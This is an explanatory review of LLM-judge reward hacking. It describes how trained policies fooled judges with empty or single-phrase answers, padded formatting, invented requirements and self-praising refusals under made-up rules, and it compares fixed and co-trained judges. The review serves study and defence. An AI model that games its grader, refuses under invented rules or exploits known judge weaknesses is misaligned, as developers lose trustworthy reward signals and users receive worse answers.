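*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) changed the reward directly. It used the same 7-billion-parameter policy and source of medical rubrics, with a Qwen3.6 model as the judge. GPT-5.4 then compared the trained policies with the original, using the same instructions as Mahmoud and colleagues.

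| Reward | Preferred to the original policy | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rubric | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| More weight on criteria for leaving things out | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Two general criteria added, for necessity and correctness | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Rubric combined with precision | 68.0% | 3,533 |

Precision here is the share of an answer's sentences that are both factually correct and needed to satisfy the rubric. The reward in the last row is the harmonic mean of precision $P$ and the rubric score $S$:

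$$\frac{2PS}{P+S}$$

A padded answer with a rubric score of 0.7 and a precision of 0.2 gets 0.31, while a more concise answer with 0.6 on both gets 0.6.

These results support the idea that the standard reward penalizes padding and errors too little. They also suggest that the balance of weights is not the main cause, because changing the weights barely helped. The two general criteria covered the right qualities, but the judge gave only one verdict per criterion on an answer of several thousand characters. Removing one bad sentence would therefore rarely change the reward, whereas precision increases it with each such removal.

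*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* offers the rival explanation that the problem comes from adding up the criteria. In a weighted sum, a policy can make up for missing the most important point by meeting several easy criteria. The researchers kept every criterion word for word and changed only how the verdicts were combined. They then scored the policies on physician-written criteria that were not used in training. The untrained policy scored 54.1, and training on the usual sum cut this to 26.0. The trained policy scored 34.9 when groups of criteria earned credit only if all of them held, and 36.7 when the judge gave a single score for the whole list. Making the answers 42% shorter resulted in a score of only 27.1, and changing the weights resulted in 25.3.

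Changing how verdicts are combined thus recovered between a third and two-fifths of the loss. The rest must have another cause, and missing penalties are a plausible one, since both explanations can be true. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) suggests that keeping the criteria the same at every step may also contribute, by encouraging answers written to a template.

### Longer rubrics and more lenient judges

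Judges apply a rule more leniently when it is part of a long list, according to Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*. An obvious repair, adding criteria for everything an answer should avoid, can therefore make a judge more lenient on each criterion. The Princeton researchers had six judges, including GPT-OSS-120B, check 500 conversations against 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's published guidelines for its models. Each judge checked every rule on its own and also all 57 in one request. For 65% to 79% of the rules, depending on the judge, the two methods gave significantly different violation rates, and in nearly all of these cases the judge was more lenient with the full list.

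In one example from Liao and colleagues, a user who feels "a bit buzzed" asks whether to take over from a drunker driver, and the AI system tells them to do so immediately. GPT-OSS-120B marked the answer as breaking the rule against encouraging illegal behaviour when it checked that rule alone, but when it checked all 57 rules, it judged that the answer encouraged safe behaviour and broke none of them.

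Liao and colleagues also compared each judge's verdict on the whole list with the verdict implied by its separate checks, where breaking one rule counts as breaking the list. The two verdicts disagreed in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations when the list had two rules and 40% to 80% when it had all 57. Leniency could explain this increase, but so could false alarms in the separate checks. If a judge wrongly reports a violation in 1% of separate checks, and these errors are independent, 57 checks will produce at least one false alarm 44% of the time. Errors don't add up this way in the comparison of individual rules, so it is better evidence of leniency. Neither comparison shows which verdict is correct, and a judge that sees one rule in isolation may be too strict.

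Mahmoud and colleagues' judges and panel each graded a whole rubric, averaging about 26 criteria, in one request. *RubricEval* (2026), a benchmark of judges' verdicts on whether answers follow instructions, found that judges were more accurate when they checked one criterion at a time. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) also found that judges' verdicts shift when they score several criteria together. If scoring criteria together made the training judge and the panel lenient in the same way, the exploitation rate would not include the resulting errors.

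However, when Mahmoud and colleagues graded medical criteria one at a time, agreement with human experts changed by less than 1.5 points. They used answers from GPT-4 models that had not been trained against a judge. Liao and colleagues didn't train a policy either, so it is still unknown whether a policy would learn to exploit the extra leniency.

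## How a weaker policy comes to fool a stronger judge

A policy can exploit a lenient judge only if it writes answers that benefit from the leniency. The third premise in the case for a strong fixed judge is that a weaker policy won't find such answers, because a policy must be at least as skilled as the judge to fool it.

### Why a weak policy might miss the errors

There are good reasons to expect a weaker policy to have trouble fooling a stronger judge. A stronger judge usually makes fewer errors, so fewer of the policy's answers will happen to benefit from one. A weak policy also explores little beyond the kinds of answers it already tends to write, and training can't reward an answer that never appears.

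Short training runs make a rare error even harder to find. If one answer in 10,000 triggers a particular error, a run as short as Wang's (10,000 to 16,000 answers) has a 20% to 37% chance of never triggering it.

Even a longer run may not be enough for a weaker policy to learn to exploit its judge. Lyu and colleagues' runs produced 76,800 answers each. At the rate their policy used tricks before they taught it any, it would have used one about eight times per run, yet the untaught policy never exploited its judge.

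### How training finds them anyway

A weaker policy can fool a stronger judge without understanding what the judge will overlook. It only needs to vary its answers during training. The judge scores them, and the update makes the high-scoring ones more common, including any that scored well by mistake.

Suppose a judge overrates a flawed style that appears in one in 10,000 of a policy's answers. Even if training did nothing to encourage it, the style would appear about 100 times in a million answers, and Liu and colleagues' longest runs produced at least 1.2 million. But training makes the style more common each time the judge rewards it, so the real count would be much higher.

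The first few high scores have an unusually large effect. If a judge gives a reward of 1 to $k$ of the $G$ answers in a group and 0 to the rest, GRPO's formula gives each rewarded answer an advantage of

$$A = \sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}$$

In a group of eight answers, a rewarded answer has an advantage of 1 if three others are also rewarded, and 2.65 if none are. Lyu and colleagues' tricks received this larger advantage on hard problems.

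The flawed style can then spread unnoticed for a long time. In this invented example, each training step raises its odds by 2%.

| Training step | Share of answers with the flawed style |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 233 | 1% |
| 354 | 10% |
| 465 | 50% |
| 576 | 90% |

A developer who inspected 100 answers at step 200 would probably see nothing wrong, yet nearly every answer would use the style within the next 400 steps. Real growth is less regular, because most early steps contain no example of the style, and once nearly every answer uses it, the differences within each group disappear. Clipping slows the growth but doesn't prevent it. Even if it limited each update to a 20% increase, 47 updates could raise a token's probability from one in 10,000 to about one in two.

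The style also has to earn more reward on average than the answers it replaces. A style that fools the judge 30% of the time won't spread on problems where the policy's ordinary answers already earn the reward 80% of the time.

When flawed answers are common from the start, they take over very quickly. In one experiment from *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the judge initially accepted 69.5% of a policy's test answers, although only 30.5% were right. After GRPO training on 320 answers, it accepted 99.4%, although only 2.2% were right. All five repetitions showed the same pattern.

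A stronger judge's errors can be harder to find, but a weaker policy can still find them. How much a stronger judge helps depends on how often ordinary variation in the policy's outputs triggers an error, and on how long training lasts.

### A small policy that fooled much stronger models

Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale show how far such a search can go. They trained smaller judges, Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to imitate their reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, using about 164,000 scored answers. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first, which they had learned to do by imitating gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. The researchers then kept each judge fixed and used it to train policies starting from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B.

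The policies exploited every judge that scored immediately, including the 14-billion-parameter judge, which was larger than any of the policies. Most policies reached the maximum score of 9 from their training judge while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. With larger judges, exploitation generally began later, and the gpt-oss-120b scores peaked higher before falling.

Liu and colleagues tried two remedies with the 14-billion-parameter judge. They added a KL divergence penalty at four strengths, and the policy exploited the judge each time. They also gave the judge a rubric for each prompt, written by gpt-oss-120b. This raised the judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b from 87.8 to 89.7, where 100 is perfect agreement, but policies still exploited it.

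Judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters that reasoned first seemed to work much better. The scores that gpt-oss-120b gave the policies rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply, much as in the invented example. But the Llama policy had learned the strategy described earlier of refusing the request under an invented rule and praising its own refusal. It did this consistently across the 100 answers the researchers inspected.

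The answers also fooled GPT-4.1, which grades the Arena-Hard benchmark by comparing each model's answers with a baseline model's. The table shows the scores, which are roughly the percentage of comparisons won, adjusted for style.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with an 8-billion-parameter judge that compares pairs | 90.8 | 86.2 |
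| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge that scores single answers | 89.6 | 39.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6 | 60.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.8 | 13.2 |

In creative writing, GPT-4.1 scored both small policies' answers higher than its own. The policy trained on pairs had learned a somewhat different strategy of adding invented requirements to the user's request and meeting them in its answer. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as real.

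The judges that supplied the reward in these runs had 4 or 8 billion parameters, no more than the Llama policy. Gpt-oss-120b only labelled the data for training those judges, and GPT-4.1 had no part in training. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when a much stronger judge provides the reward.

A small policy fooled two far stronger models without training against them, which counts against the idea that fooling a model takes equal skill. If one of those models had been the judge during training, the first clumsy versions of the strategy might have earned no reward, and training would not have refined them. Or the direct feedback might have led the policy to a working strategy sooner.

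The instructions to gpt-oss-120b already told it to look for answers written to win a high score and to rate them very poorly. Liu and colleagues added warnings about this particular strategy, but gpt-oss-120b still missed it.

The strategy didn't emerge equally in every run. Policies that started from Qwen models did less well on Arena-Hard, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the starting model. The judge's training also mattered. A 4-billion-parameter judge trained by reinforcement learning alone, without imitating gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost as often as one that had imitated it (85.1 against 85.9). But the policies trained with this judge fooled only that judge, and their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. This fits the suspicion that imitation passed on gpt-oss-120b's blind spots along with its reasoning.

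### A 72-billion-parameter judge that accepted empty answers

In other cases, a strong fixed judge did supply the reward. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge. The judge had a reference answer to each of the 30,000 questions, so it only had to decide whether the policy's answer matched.

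The training collapsed. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and its KL divergence from the starting model surged despite a penalty on it. The researchers then tested the policy on 5,000 other questions. It hardly ever attempted a solution, and 94% of its answers were only the same short opening phrase. The judge accepted about 90% of the answers as correct.

This is a clear counterexample to the third premise. The judge had ten times as many parameters as the policy, came from the same family, and had the right answers. After writing about 120,000 answers, the policy fooled the judge with almost the simplest output a language model can produce.

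Zhao and colleagues tested how common the weakness was by giving a range of judges ten answers without content, such as a punctuation mark or the opening of a solution. The judges also received the questions, drawn from five datasets, and the reference answers. The table compares the results with each judge's accuracy on VerifyBench, a public benchmark of more ordinary answers.

| Judge | Accuracy on VerifyBench | Empty answers accepted, average | Empty answers accepted, worst case |
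|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 80.0% | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Retrained Qwen2.5-7B | 94.5% | 0.1% | 2.9% |
| Retrained Qwen2.5-32B | 95.2% | 0.8% | 5.4% |

The larger Qwen judge was more accurate on ordinary answers but accepted empty answers about five times as often as the smaller judge. Across the Qwen2.5 models, this acceptance rate did not rise steadily with size. It was lowest at 0.5 billion parameters, though that model was useless as a judge. The rate was high at 1.5 to 3 billion, low at 7 to 14 billion and high again at 32 and 72 billion.

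Zhao and colleagues suggest that the largest judges sometimes solve the problem themselves and then compare the reference with their own solution instead of the policy's. If so, the judge's greater ability causes the error. As a partial test, they removed the question from the judge's prompt, which left it nothing to solve. The 72-billion-parameter judge then accepted no empty answers on school arithmetic, down from 88%, and 3% on harder mathematics, down from 79%. On open-ended reasoning questions, however, it still accepted 50%, down from 62%, so the explanation is incomplete at best.

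Asking the judges to reason step by step and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the average acceptance rate from 67% to 51% for the 72-billion-parameter judge but raised it from 13% to 40% for the 7-billion-parameter one.

The last two rows of the table show the researchers' proposed fix. They started with an existing set of 160,000 graded answers. For 20,000 of the questions, they had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution, kept only its first sentence and labelled it as wrong. They then trained new judges on the combined set. These judges rejected nearly all the empty answers, none of which had appeared in the added examples, and the 7-billion-parameter judge agreed with human graders as closely as GPT-4o did.

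Much of the improvement came from ordinary judge training. Another 7-billion-parameter judge, trained only on the original 160,000 answers, accepted 1.1% of the empty answers on average. The added examples mainly lowered the worst-case rate, from 11.5% to 2.9%.

Zhao and colleagues tested the retrained judges only on fixed answers and did not report using them to train a policy. A new policy might find a different weakness, and variants of the sentences known to fool judges are easy to find. The researchers searched a large collection of short sentences for similar ones, and one of those they found fooled GPT-4o on half of the arithmetic questions.

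### Exploits that two other projects found by accident

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes an exploit that appeared during a study of something else. Su trained each of four starting models with four mixes of rewards, making 16 runs. GPT-4o graded the answers to factual questions and was given the correct answer to each.

One run, which trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy only on factual questions, looked normal for about 400 steps. Then GPT-4o's acceptance rate on held-out questions jumped from about 5% to about 95% within a few hundred steps. The jump came from a change in style, not from any gain in factual knowledge. The policy had begun filling its answers with headings, bullet points and invented background sections, and GPT-4o tended to accept wrong answers written that way.

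Su confirmed this by checking whether the answers contained the correct answer or its main words. On a fixed sample of 150 questions at the end of training, GPT-4o accepted 31.3% of the answers, but only 6.7% contained the correct one. Su doesn't explain why this acceptance rate is so much lower than the 95% in the training curve. GPT-4o gave the same grade in all five repetitions to at least 95% of the answers, so random grading errors don't explain the gap between acceptance and correctness.

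Su also asked GPT-4o to add headings and bullet points to other models' answers without changing their content. This raised the acceptance rate of the untrained policy's answers from 5.3% to 17.3%, which suggests that the bias existed before training and the policy learned to exploit it. However, GPT-4o may also have corrected some answers while rewriting them. Rewrites by GPT-5 produced larger gains, which fits either explanation.

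Only one of the 16 runs went wrong. Four runs used rewards for mathematics alone and so could not exploit GPT-4o's grading of factual answers, which makes one in 12 the fairer count. This gives some support to the third premise, since a strong judge with the correct answers held up in most runs. But a developer who had tried only a few runs would probably have concluded that the judge was safe.

Su later replaced GPT-4o's long grading instructions with a much shorter prompt and saw no more exploitation. It is hard to tell whether the new prompt was the reason, because exploitation was already rare. If each run had a one-in-12 chance of exploitation, 12 new runs would all avoid it about 35% of the time even if the new prompt had no effect.

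Another case comes from *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that carry out tasks in a simulated smartphone. Its grading program compares an agent's actions with a correct sequence written by people. It requires exact matches for details such as an email's recipient, and uses a language model to judge free text such as the email's content.

When Froger and colleagues used this program as the reward for reinforcement learning, an agent learned to exploit it on search tasks. These tasks require only one graded action, a message with the final answer, so the reward depends almost entirely on the verdict of the language model judge. The agent filled its messages with more and more complicated code until the judge wrongly accepted them. The researchers added a general check on the style of the message, and the exploit didn't return in later experiments. They don't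 name the agent's model or the judge when they describe the exploit, so it's unclear how much stronger the judge was.

In all three projects, the judge could see a correct answer and so had all the information it needed, but the policy found outputs that disrupted a simple comparison. Wang's 7-billion-parameter judge had no correct answer to consult, and may have accepted fluent wrong solutions because it missed the mistakes. Being better than the policy at solving the problems does little to protect a judge from outputs that disrupt the comparison, though developers can test it on known examples before training.

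These cases show that a weaker policy can exploit a strong fixed judge, but not how often this happens. Researchers are more likely to write about a run that collapsed than about one where nothing unusual happened.

### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

An earlier example of a weak system learning to beat a much stronger one comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent to play against a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest public Go program. The opponent used less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, even though it lost to human amateurs.

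The opponent had found a type of position that KataGo misjudges. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring, a danger that people can easily learn to see. Having KataGo search more positions helped, but the opponent still won 72% of games when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, far more than it needs to beat the best human players.

The parallel with judges is imperfect. The Go opponent could consult KataGo's neural network about any position and used it to plan its moves, while a policy sees only the scores of its own answers. The opponent also began with random play and would have lost almost every game against the full program, so the researchers first trained it against earlier, weaker versions.

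A fixed judge offers no such easy stage. If none of a policy's flawed answers ever earns a reward, training can't reinforce them. This is the best argument for the third premise. But a language model starts out far better than random, and the judges in these experiments accepted some flawed answers from the beginning.

Attempts to repair KataGo are relevant to repairing judges. Wang and colleagues' first opponent tricked KataGo into ending the game too early. They blocked that trick with a fixed rule and trained again, and the new opponent found the weakness with rings. KataGo's developer then added examples of ring positions to its training, and later versions defended well against the original ring attack.

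*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested that defence and two others by training new opponents. Against the December 2023 version of KataGo, one opponent won 91% of games with an entirely new trick, after training with 6% of the computation used to train KataGo. Another won 65% with a variant of the ring attack. The second opponent's win rate fell to 27% when KataGo searched 16 times as many positions, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research by the safety organisation FAR.AI.

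For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. Given enough search, the final program usually beat all the earlier attackers. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the program, won 81% of games at a moderate search setting. The third defence used a different type of neural network from KataGo's, and the ring attack worked on that too.

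The defences had some value, because attacks on the defended programs generally succeeded less often when the programs searched more. However, a program's success against known attacks was a poor guide to its success against new ones, and the evidence for Zhao and colleagues' retrained judges covers only known attacks. Froger and colleagues' style check passed a harder test, in which they trained an agent against the repaired program, but they report only that they saw no further exploitation in their own follow-up experiments.

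## Whether the judge should stay fixed or be updated

KataGo's developer could add ring positions to its training and release a repaired version, but a fixed judge gets no repairs until the run ends. The fourth premise in the case for a strong fixed judge is that leaving it unrepaired during the run does little harm and keeps training stable. The alternative is co-training, in which the judge, or a critic that helps it, learns alongside the policy.

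### Reasons to keep the judge fixed

With a fixed judge, any change in the average score comes from the policy. Let $S(\pi, J)$ be the average score that judge $J$ gives to the answers of policy $\pi$. If training changes both models, from $\pi_0$ and $J_0$ to $\pi_1$ and $J_1$, the score changes by

$$\underbrace{S(\pi_1,J_0) - S(\pi_0,J_0)}_{\text{from the policy}} + \underbrace{S(\pi_1,J_1) - S(\pi_1,J_0)}_{\text{from the judge}}$$

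Suppose the average score rises from 0.50 to 0.62, but the original judge would have given the new answers 0.58. The policy then accounts for 0.08 of the rise and a more lenient judge for 0.04. A developer who updates the judge can still separate the two by keeping a copy of the original, so fixing the judge is convenient here but not necessary. The 0.08 from the policy includes exploitation as well as real improvement.

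*Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* makes the most explicit argument for keeping the judge fixed. It trains chemistry models on tasks that run in both directions, such as describing a molecule and reconstructing it from the description. One copy of the model writes the description, and its reward is based on how likely a frozen copy is to reconstruct the original molecule from that description. The paper argues that a changing reward makes it unclear which outputs deserved credit, and that this can destabilize training.

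The moving target created by updating the judge is less of a worry under GRPO than it sounds, because a judge that becomes uniformly harsher from one update to the next doesn't change the target. The target changes only if the judge starts ranking answers to the same prompt differently, which is the purpose of updating it.

The chemistry judge is also no stronger than the policy, since both start as the same model. In an iterative version, the improved model becomes the judge for the reverse task in the next round, and performance in both directions improved over four rounds. Freezing the judge didn't prevent exploitation. When the task was to predict which chemicals react to form a given product, the policy could earn a high reward by copying the product into its answer. A program that checks whether the output consists of several distinct, valid chemicals blocked this. With the check, 32.3%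 of answers were exactly right, compared with 15.7% without it.

The practical arguments for a fixed judge are stronger. A fixed judge can be a hosted model such as GPT-4o, which outside developers can query but whose weights they can't update during a run. Fixing the judge also saves compute. *RLLM* (Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues) used 128 GPUs to train a 32-billion-parameter judge and 64 to train the 1.7-billion-parameter policy, though not necessarily for the same length of time. And if a developer tests a fixed judge on known tricks before training, the results remain valid throughout the run.

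### When the reward moves with the policy

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that when policies and judges adapt to each other, they often end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them.

The extreme case is a policy that supplies its own reward. In *Co-RL*, Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with several such rewards. When the model was rewarded for matching the majority of its own answers, accuracy collapsed late in training. When it was rewarded for confidence, its answers became excessively long and the differences in reward shrank, weakening the training signal for GRPO.

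This result counts against self-judging, but it doesn't show that the judge should stay fixed. The stable alternative in the same experiments was a pair of models that both kept updating, each rewarded for matching the other's majority answer. By the end of training, both the Qwen model and its Llama partner were about 22 points more accurate on the MATH-500 test than when each trained on its own majority answers. In the paper's main results, the gap for the Qwen model on this test is only 2 points, presumably because those scores come from before the collapse. A developer who stopped self-judged training before the collapse would therefore lose little accuracy, but would need some outside measure to know when to stop.

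Yang and colleagues also analyze a simplified version of this training, which helps to show what a fixed judge protects against. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy answers a given problem correctly, and $j$ the same probability for the model that judges it. The policy changes at the rate

$$\dot{p} = q(p)\,\left(2V(j) - 1\right)$$

where $V(j)$ is the chance that the judge's majority answer is right and $q(p)$ is always positive. The policy therefore moves towards the right answer if $j$ is above one half and away from it if $j$ is below. If both models update at the same rate, they both end up right when $p + j$ is above 1 and both end up wrong when it is below 1. A policy that judges itself ends up right only if $p$ starts above one half. Holding $j$ constant in the equation gives the result for a fixed judge.

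| Policy starts right | Judge starts right | Policy judges itself | Fixed judge | Both update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| 20% | 90% | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 90% | 20% | Right | Wrong | Right |

When a very weak policy trains with a strong judge, updating both can make the judge adopt the policy's wrong answer, while keeping the judge fixed improves the policy. If the judge has a blind spot that the policy lacks, keeping the judge fixed makes a good policy worse. With a strong judge, the first situation should be much more common than the second.

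The model leaves out exploitation, however. Its judge only votes for an answer of its own and never reads the policy's work, so persuasive writing can't fool it. In the paper's closest real comparison, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model supervised a 7-billion-parameter one without learning from it in return. The larger model averaged 55.8% over seven tests, compared with 57.4% when the two supervised each other. But the supervisor was weaker than the model it trained, so the result provides little evidence about strong fixed judges.

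### How a fixed judge falls behind

A judge may be reliable on a policy's early answers but less reliable on its later ones. This is a form of distribution shift, where the data a model is used on differs from the data it was trained or tested on.

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured how much accuracy judges lose when the answers come from newer models. They sorted nine models into an older, weaker group, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of competition-style math problems, and a newer, stronger group, which solved 42% to 50%. They then trained judges with 8 to 24 billion parameters to pick the right answer from a pair, one right and one wrong, written by the same model.

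After training on the older models' answers, all nine combinations of judge and training method did worse on the newer models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Training on the newer answers instead raised accuracy on them by 0.3 to 7.6 points. In eight of the nine combinations, judges trained on the newer answers did better on them than on the older ones, so the newer answers weren't simply harder to judge.

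Singh and colleagues recovered much of the loss by taking three judges trained on older answers and training them further on newer ones. Two came within a point of judges trained only on newer answers, while the third was still 3.3 points behind.

These losses are modest and come from a change of model, not from a policy training against the judge. They also occurred in judges with specialized training, so a general-purpose judge might lose less. *Unlocking the Critic* reported little such loss in its frozen judge.

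Exploitation is the more serious problem, because a fixed judge never corrects an error that the policy has found. The 72-billion-parameter judge that accepted empty answers would have kept rewarding them however long the run lasted. An updated judge could learn to reject them, but only if its training signal marked them as wrong.

### An updated judge that avoided a collapse

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) directly compared a fixed judge with an updated one. The researchers trained two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on 10,000 mathematics problems. The judge was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model they had trained to compare solutions with reference answers.

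With the fixed judge, the Qwen policy's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 58% to below 52% around step 120, while its reward jumped to nearly 1. With the updated judge, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy reached 58.05%. The table shows average accuracy over five tests. It also includes a third reward from Math-Verify, a program that extracts the final answer and compares it with the reference.

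| Reward | Qwen policy | Llama policy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Fixed judge | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Math-Verify | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Updated judge | 58.0% | 42.7% |

These averages come from the paper's individual test scores. The paper reports 38.9% for the Qwen policy with the fixed judge, but the individual scores don't match that figure and show a worse collapse.

The experiment doesn't test a stronger fixed judge. The judge was the same size as the Qwen policy and only slightly larger than the Llama one, although it had specialized training and access to the reference answers. The result shows that a small fixed judge can fail badly where an updated judge of the same size doesn't.

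The updates depend on Math-Verify. At each step, Hong and colleagues take one of the policy's answers that the program accepts as the good example. A language model rewrites it so that it reaches a wrong result, and the rewrite becomes the bad example if the program rejects it. The judge then learns to score the good example above the bad one by minimizing

$$-\log \sigma\left(R_{\text{good}} - R_{\text{bad}}\right)$$

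where $R$ is the judge's raw score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. The update is larger when the judge ranks the pair wrongly. If it scores the good example one point higher, the loss is 0.31, and if it scores the bad one a point higher, the loss is 1.31.

This works because Math-Verify rarely accepts a wrong answer. In a test on 1,098 solutions, 345 of the 360 it accepted were right. But it also rejected 204 right answers, usually because of their format. A rejection is therefore weak evidence that a rewrite is wrong, so the method relies mainly on the instruction to make it wrong.

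The bad examples are also rewrites of good answers, not the answers that fooled the judge. If the program accepts none of the policy's answers to a problem, that problem adds nothing to the judge's training. The method can therefore keep a policy from starting to exploit the judge, but it might not correct one that has already stopped giving right answers.

The updated judge's accuracy on a fixed benchmark stayed near 89.7% throughout the updates, compared with 89.4% for the fixed judge. These scores did not indicate that one judge would hold up in training and the other would collapse.

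For these problems, though, the updated judge was barely needed, since using Math-Verify as the reward gave results only about half a point lower for each policy. The more interesting use would be on tasks where a program can check some answers but not most, which this experiment didn't include.

### Updating what gets checked

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) updates a critic but leaves the final verdict to an outside validator. When the policy writes a short biography, the critic picks one claim that is probably false, and a program checks it against Wikipedia. The critic earns the reward if the claim is false, and the policy earns it otherwise. For code, the critic proposes a test that the policy's code will probably fail.

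The idea is that an answer is fully correct only if it passes every possible check, so its worst failure decides the outcome:

$$\max_{\text{policy}}\ \min_{\text{critic}}\ \mathbb{E}\left[R(a, c)\right]$$

Here $R(a,c)$ is 1 if answer $a$ passes check $c$ and 0 otherwise. If one of 20 claims in a biography is false, a random check finds it 5% of the time. A good critic finds it much more often, so the method needs fewer checks. For eight-sentence biographies by an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy, the method raised the share of correct facts from 65% to 89% with about 77,000 checks. A method that checked every fact needed 439,000 checks to reach 87%.

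Wu and colleagues then froze the critic to see whether updating it mattered. The table shows the average number of facts per biography for a 4-billion-parameter policy.

| Training | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Fixed critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Updated critic | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |
| Random verdicts from the validator | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |

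The paper treats the fixed critic's result as superficial because the policy raised its share of correct facts partly by stating fewer facts. The criticism is fair if biographies should be informative. But the policy trained with the fixed critic also stated fewer wrong facts, so a developer who cared most about avoiding errors might prefer the fixed critic.

The results for code favor updating more clearly. The share of the fixed critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds. A better policy leaves fewer errors to find, which could explain some of the fall, but the updated critic's share stayed above 39% even though its policy improved more. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the policy reached 92.1% with the fixed critic and 93.3% with the updated one, a difference of only about two problems.

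Both critics started from the same model as the policy, so this isn't a test of a stronger judge either. Updating the critic also depended on a reliable outside source of verdicts. When the validator's verdicts were random, training left the policy slightly worse than it began.

### Training a strong judge once on the policy's own answers

A developer can adapt a judge to the policy before the policy's training begins, then keep the judge fixed. Whitehouse and colleagues did this with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy and a much stronger 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge. They had the untrained policy write 16 answers to each of a set of difficult mathematics problems, and GPT-OSS-120B labelled each answer right or wrong. They then trained the judge on about 18,800 of these labelled answers, giving it a reward of 1 whenever its verdict matched the label.

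The researchers kept the judge fixed and used it to train the policy for up to 1,000 steps, without giving the judge reference answers. The table compares this judge with several others. The last column shows the policy's average accuracy on five mathematics contests.

| Judge | Judge's accuracy | Policy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | | 35.2% |
| 1.7 billion parameters, no judge training | 56.6% | 38.8% |
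| 1.7 billion, trained on the policy's answers | 56.9% | 37.8% |
| 32 billion, no judge training | 70.3% | 41.9% |
| 32 billion, trained on Llama-3.1-8B's answers | | 41.1% |
| 32 billion, trained on Qwen3-8B's answers | | 40.4% |
| 32 billion, trained on the policy's answers | 81.1% | 43.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, no judge training | | 41.3% |

This is good evidence for a strong fixed judge. The policy improved by 8.2 points with the best judge, without the collapse that Hong and colleagues saw. Size mattered more than adaptation, since the 32-billion-parameter judge did better without special training than the small judge did after training on the policy's answers.

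Some of the improvement may have little to do with the judge's accuracy. The small judge was right only 56.6% of the time on a test where guessing would probably score about 50%, yet the policy trained with it gained 3.6 points. As with Wang's policies, training may have made the model more consistent on problems it could already solve.

It also mattered whose answers the judge was trained on. A judge trained on another model's answers became more accurate on that model's answers, but the policy ended up slightly worse than with an untrained judge. This is consistent with Singh and colleagues' finding that judges are less reliable on unfamiliar answers. However, the differences are small for a test of five contests with about 30 problems each. Training the 32-billion-parameter judge on the policy's answers gained only 1.5 points.

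This judge did better than GPT-OSS-120B, which had labelled its training data, possibly because GPT-OSS-120B could have used the problems' reference answers when labelling but did not have them when judging. Training a judge on such labels also carries a risk. Liu and colleagues' small judges learned from GPT-OSS-120B too, and some of their policies found a strategy that fooled both the small judges and GPT-OSS-120B.

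### What a developer gives up

None of these experiments compares a strong fixed judge with a weaker judge that keeps updating. The closest comparison is between Whitehouse and colleagues' untrained 32-billion-parameter judge and their small judge trained on the policy's answers. The policy trained with the larger judge finished 4.1 points ahead, but the small judge was trained only once, before the policy began to change, and its accuracy barely improved. A judge that updated successfully throughout the run might have done better.

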